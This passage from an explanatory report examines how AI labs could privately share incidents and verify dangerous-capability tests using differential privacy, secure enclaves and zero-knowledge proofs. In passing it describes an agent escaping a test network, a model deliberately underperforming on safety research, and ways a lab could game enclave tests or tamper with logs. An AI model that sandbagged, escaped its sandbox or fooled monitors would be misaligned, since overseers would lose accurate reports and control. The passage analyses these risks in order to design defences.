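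Differential privacy is the standard defense. The organizers add random noise to the total so that nobody can infer much about any one lab. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. With an ε of 1, changing one lab's entry can make any published result at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. If each lab can enter at most five incidents, organizers usually draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 5/ε. At an ε of 1, that noise exceeds 5 in either direction about 37% of the time, so a true total of 5 could easily come out as −1 or 11.

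The labs could accept weaker protection to get a more accurate answer. With an ε of 5, the noise would exceed 1 about 37% of the time, which is tolerable, but some results could be 148 times as likely for one entry as for another, which is hardly any protection. An error of five can obscure a total from six labs, though it would barely matter in Boston's 2023 count of 165,475 employees.

*Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, shows that SCRAM's totals reveal sensitive facts about individual companies and that existing privacy methods work badly for small groups. One of its two remedies turns numbers into yes-or-no questions and randomizes some of the answers. In the simplest version of this idea, each lab secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the lab tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails, so others can't be sure that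 a yes is true.

With six labs, the coin flips also make the count unreliable. If four labs have the problem, the organizers should expect 3.5 yeses on average: 3 from those four labs and 0.5 from the other two. They estimate the true number by doubling the yeses and subtracting 3. That estimate is typically off by about two labs, so they couldn't reliably tell whether two labs had the problem or all six. Magrefty's version may do better, but six is a very small group for any method.

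Labs could instead publish less than the exact total. For example, they could compute only whether at least three of them had seen a problem. A lab whose own answer made the difference could still infer something about the rest if it knew some of the other labs' answers.

### Honest answers in a shared language

Matching works only if labs describe the same kind of event in the same way. If Lab A records the contractor's open link as a "network fault" and Lab B records its own as an "agent escape", the software will find no match, and both labs may wrongly conclude that no other lab has had the problem. Broad categories produce false matches, because almost every lab has had some kind of network fault. Reynolds and colleagues call the lack of standard definitions a key challenge even in cybersecurity, which has had decades to agree on them.

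A new danger is even harder to compare, because it has no code until someone has described it to the other labs. Labs can avoid this problem when they have an exact identifier to compare, such as an internet address or a contractor's name.

These protocols don't stop a lab from entering a false number. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) lists correctness as one of two properties that any such computation should have, but correctness only means that the software calculates the right result from whatever the participants enter. Lab B could enter 0 to protect its reputation, or because it had never searched its records. Anthropic would have entered 0 in good faith until late July 2026, three months after its earliest incident.

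Software could take the number directly from Lab B's incident log. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools can guarantee where data came from but not that the data are right. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a lab ran an agreed calculation, but they can't reveal an incident that nobody recorded.

Even if the total is honest, Lab B can't learn from a count of five escapes whether agents guessed passwords, found open links or exploited unknown flaws. SCRAM partly solved this problem by asking companies which defenses had failed, and AI labs could do the same with a list of causes. But more questions would produce more small totals, and each would make it easier to work out which lab had which problem.

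There are still few specific proposals for AI incidents. Gekker and colleagues call for privacy-preserving ways to share incidents and a common way to classify them. No frontier developer appears to have announced comparing incidents with a rival this way.

### The two cases

In the incident case, private set intersection could help Lab B find a problem it doesn't know it has. Lab A enters the address of the gateway through which its agent left the practice network. Lab B enters every outside address that appears in its own test records. If the gateway's address is among them, Lab B learns which records to examine and can start that night. The address stays hidden from any lab that has never used the gateway, and Lab B doesn't have to show anyone its records.

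Lab B doesn't need a shared vocabulary for this comparison, and it can check a match against its own files. But the labs would need to have the software ready and use it routinely, because a sudden request from Lab A to compare gateways would suggest that something had gone wrong. If the software isn't ready, Lab A should send the other labs a message naming the contractor.

An escrow could be used for the first warning only if it had a short time limit. If no other lab filed a matching report within, say, six hours, the escrow agent would send out the contractor's name and the remedy anyway. In the following weeks, a secret count of the labs with the same fault would show whether the contractor's problem was isolated or repeated.

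None of these methods helps Lab A in court, because a judge can still order it to hand over its own records of the incident.

In the evaluation case, the six labs could count how many of them have had a model pass a biology test and then fail it when retested with better tools. They wouldn't have to trust a sharing center with their answers. If Lab A enters 1 and the others enter 0, Lab B learns from the total that a competitor has found a weakness in a test much like its own, but not which tools to add.

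Private set intersection can't fill that gap. If each lab listed the elicitation techniques it has tried, the software would show only the techniques both labs already know, but Lab B needs the one that only Lab A knows. An escrow has the same defect, because Lab A's report about the search tool and the self-checking would open only if another lab had made the same discovery.

Lab A could still use the comparison to decide whether to warn Lab B. If Lab A entered self-checking and found no match, it would learn that Lab B probably hadn't tried self-checking and that Lab B's earlier pass was unreliable. Lab A could then reveal its secret only where that would make a difference. Lab B might hesitate to take part, because doing so would show a competitor a gap in its safety testing six weeks before a launch.

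## Can a rival check a result without seeing the model or the test?

Secure hardware can run one company's secret test on another company's secret model. Google and several partners did this in 2026 with one of Google's smaller commercial models. Lab A could use the same approach to run its biology test on Lab B's model without showing Lab B the prompts. But no two rival developers appear to have tried it, and the machine in Google's trial was too small for the largest models. A bad test can also be run correctly and still give a misleading result, which is how Lab B's model passed in the first place.

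### Why a warning might need proof

Lab A would gain time from a false alarm that delayed Lab B's launch. Lab B has a reason to play down a danger, because a comfortable pass keeps regulators and journalists away. Either lab could mislead without lying outright, by choosing which results to report. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a frontier lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best one.

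Lab B could check the warning by repeating its own test with Lab A's method. But Lab A may want to keep that method secret, and normally either Lab A has to risk sending its prompts to Lab B, or Lab B has to risk giving its model's weights to Lab A. A secure enclave is supposed to let them run the test without either lab taking that risk.

### How an enclave earns trust

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even while processing them. It was originally meant to protect a customer's data from the cloud company that owns the machine. Trask and colleagues describe how secure enclaves work.

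1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. A technician who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.
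3. The software measures itself as it loads. Each layer, from the firmware up to the testing program, makes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Changing a single character of the software would change the hash.
4. The chip signs a report that lists these hashes, which is called an attestation. The report includes a new public key from the enclave, so a lab can encrypt files that only this enclave can open.
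5. A hash is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. The programmers therefore publish their source code in a form that always builds into exactly the same file. Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes, and a single person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution.
6. Each lab checks the attestation for itself. It verifies the signature, compares every hash and confirms that the report contains a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report. It sends its files only if everything matches.

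The labs still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software are secret and nobody outside the company can rebuild them. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud operator won't work together against them. Researchers have broken enclave hardware in laboratory attacks, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several.

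Two labs can share an enclave if both have read the program that will run in it. But a developer's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and a tester's code may too. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes ordinary arithmetic from public AI software and excludes anything that could send data out. Lab B could then see that Lab A's hidden code could not copy the model's weights to the internet, without learning what the code did.

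### Google's double-blind tests

Google announced its trial in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam. Developers can accidentally train a model on test questions, and its scores then mean little. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

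Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The audit group AVERI tested it with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains the AILuminate safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, which were designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

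The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. The parties can first exchange mock versions of their files so each can write code to fit the other's. They then upload the real files, and nothing runs until both have approved the code. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special privileges.

The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

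Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored. They put the overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA and not from the trial. The main result is that two organizations trusted the arrangement with real secrets. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, but they are open about three weaknesses:

- Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or limit it to approved operations. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.
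- Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because Google uses private signing keys to build it.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is meant to be safe even if the cloud operator is dishonest, but AVERI had to rely partly on Google to confirm that the enclave was genuine.

An earlier trial, in 2024, used no secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI institute ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of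 AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that Anthropic could read the institute's testing code, though not the biology questions.

By 2026 the organizers could also hide parts of the code, but human work was still the main constraint. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

### What does the secrecy cost?

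The price depends mostly on the type of chip. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave could use only ordinary processors, which are slow at running AI models.

| Where the model ran | Tokens (word fragments) per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
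| Similar processor without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| AI chip without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. Most of the difference came from the slow processor, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure fits the ordinary processor without an enclave.

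Compression may matter more than the price in tests for dangerous abilities. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the AI chip. A lab that compressed its model to fit an enclave could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

Newer AI chips have enclaves built in, so they avoid most of this penalty. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, reports an overhead of 33% to 38% for tests that examine a model's inner workings as it runs. Lab A's improved biology test cost about $2,000, so a 38% overhead would add only about $760.

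### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In principle, it would let Lab B prove a test result without anyone having to trust a chip maker or a cloud company.

1. Lab B publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, such as a hash.
2. It runs the model on a test question.
3. It produces a proof that the committed weights, given this question, lead to this answer.
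4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

Most of the work lies in proving that the model multiplied large grids of numbers, called matrices, correctly. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a shortcut that works on small matrices too. Suppose a model multiplies two of them:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Result |
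|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

To check the result, pick a random number z and combine the four entries into one total, 19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³. If z is 10, the total is 54,539. The original matrices must give the same total by another route:

(1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z) = 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539

If Lab B had altered the result and couldn't predict z, the totals would almost certainly differ. The proof shows that the totals match without revealing the weights. For one multiplication in a real model, this cuts the number of steps to prove from about 88 million to about 4 million.

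Even so, the proofs take far too long. Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and timed eight of its components on a powerful desktop computer. Proving one multiplication for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds, or about 57 hours. Roughly 95% of that time was spent on the weights, and Lab B could reuse this part of the proof for later questions, so the next 24 tokens would take about two and a half hours.

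But the model repeats this multiplication in each of its 61 layers, so 24 tokens would take six and a half days, not counting the model's other operations. Wang expects a version for graphics chips to be faster by several orders of magnitude. If it were 1,000 times faster, and Lab B's model wrote 5,000 tokens for each of 100 biology tasks, a single machine would still need about 135 days for this one operation. Many machines could share the work, but running them would cost money.

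Checking a finished proof took only about a third of a second. A regulator could check thousands of results in an hour if Lab B could produce that many proofs.

The proof would apply to a slightly altered copy of the model rather than the original. DeepSeek-V3 uses decimal numbers, which these proofs handle badly, so Wang converted everything to whole numbers and approximated some rare values. The conversion increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes.

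*Beyond Training* estimates that attested enclaves are two to three years from routine use in running models, and that zero-knowledge proofs are five to ten years away. Even faster proofs wouldn't suit Lab A's purpose. They would hide the model, but Lab B has to run the model itself and would therefore see Lab A's test prompts.

### A genuine result can still mislead

An enclave could have certified Lab B's original pass, because the test really ran and the model really got a low score. The chip's signature couldn't have shown that the model would have scored higher with a search tool and self-checking. Lab A's scores of 38 and 64 were likewise both genuine.

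A model may also perform below its ability, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research. The enclave would then accurately certify a result that understates what the model can do.

A signature also can't show that a test measures real danger. A model might solve 64 of 100 biology tasks because they resemble textbook questions, yet be little help to someone with a failed experiment. Another model might score low because the tasks leave out the step where beginners usually get stuck. Biologists have to read the questions to judge this, so keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults.

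Lab B could also test one model and sell another. Beers and Toner listed protection against such a switch as future work. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the model in an enclave for customers too. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the signed test result and does not start if they differ. Each answer then comes with evidence that the tested model produced it. Lab B would have to change how it serves every customer. *Beyond Training* found no sign in Anthropic's or OpenAI's documentation that either company runs its models this way, and found that none of the vendors it examined signs its test results.

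A model can become more dangerous after the test even if its weights don't change. If Lab B later gives customers a better search tool, the model can do more in practice, but the hash of its weights stays the same.

### Redesigning the test for rivals

AVERI doesn't sell a chatbot, so Google could let it read Gemini's answers. Lab B couldn't give Lab A the same access, because the answers might contain instructions for making a weapon and would show a competitor how good an unreleased model is. A program that both labs had approved would therefore have to grade the answers inside the enclave. Automatic graders make mistakes, as OpenAI found when it tested Claude, so the labs might ask a few outside biologists to read a sample of the answers.

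Only Lab B should receive the result, and it should learn only whether its model crossed the threshold. Lab B would then have no reason to cheat, because nobody else would see whether it passed. Keeping the result from Lab A would also avoid giving a competitor a clue about when Lab B will launch. PySyft already lets the parties choose who gets the output.

Lab B might still cheat to learn Lab A's method. It could hide an instruction in its code that makes the model fail whenever a prompt contains the word "search", then learn from the result whether the word was there. The instruction might need only arithmetic from the approved list, because the information would leave through the result itself. Lab B could get the answer to one yes-or-no question about the prompts from each run, so it could learn a lot from 20 runs. The labs should agree on a small number of runs in advance and require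 a new review if Lab B changes its code between runs.

The search tool is harder to handle, because a sealed enclave can't send queries to the internet. A query could leak Lab A's prompts or part of Lab B's model. Lab A would have to load a fixed collection of scientific papers into the enclave for the model to search, but it should first repeat the test on its own model using only that collection. If the score fell from 64 to 55, the sealed test would miss the danger that Lab A wanted to warn about.

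The labs would also need a neutral place to run the test. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, and all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A lab that competes with Google may not want Google's services to attest to the enclave that holds its unreleased model. Each lab could verify the attestation independently, but this would first require an operating system that outsiders can rebuild.

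Lab B would probably also demand stricter limits on hidden code than AVERI did, and Lab A would want the same protection for its prompts. Replacing Gemini's proprietary code was too much work even for a trial where everyone wanted to cooperate.

Model size is currently the hardest limit. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which would require at least 13 chips like the one in Google's trial. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many such chips through encrypted links, but the organizers of the 2024 trial had already warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets about a model.

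### The two cases

In the evaluation case, an enclave, like an intermediary's test, would let Lab B act on Lab A's warning without taking Lab A's word for it. It would offer much better protection than a promise not to read the test logs, because Lab B's staff would have no readable logs.

If Lab B's model crossed the threshold, Lab B would still need to know which kind of use to guard against. Lab A could then reveal the search tool and the self-checking, as it might have done at the start. The enclave would have been useful even so, because Lab A would have kept its secret if Lab B's model was safe.

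Six weeks would be enough only if the labs had already settled the contracts, as they would need to with an intermediary, and had also reviewed most of the code. Lab A would have to identify itself to Lab B unless an intermediary brought the test on its behalf. Using an intermediary would also fit the existing design better, because an outside tester already filled that role in Google's trial.

Lab A could instead use an enclave to prove its own finding. It would run the old and new tests on its own model and send Lab B a signed statement that the result had changed from a pass to a fail. But Lab A would have chosen both the model and the test, and it could have trained the model to do badly without tools. The statement would be stronger evidence if the questions came from a reserve like MLCommons', which Lab A couldn't have seen in advance.

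An enclave works much less well for the incident case because the event is over. If Lab A edited its records to shorten the agent's visit from eleven minutes to two, the enclave would process the edited records and sign the result.

Lab A could avoid this by running its agents in an enclave from the start and having the enclave sign a log during the run. But a sealed enclave is unsuitable for some cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given its agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. Sealing its July test would have kept the agents away from real people and organizations, but also removed something the institute wanted to measure. After the incident, the institute tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring.

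Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tampered with its own test environment, because the software would no longer match its hash. This safeguard wouldn't have stopped Lab A's agent, which changed none of the lab's software.

Lab B doesn't need proof of the incident that night, because it can inspect its own connections in less time than it would take to set up an enclave, and a false alarm would waste only an evening. Proof might matter later, if the server's owner or an insurer doubted Lab A's account. If the contractor's equipment had signed its traffic records at the time, Lab A could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the connection lasted eleven minutes without revealing the rest of the log. Proving facts about a short log is far easier than proving them about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.
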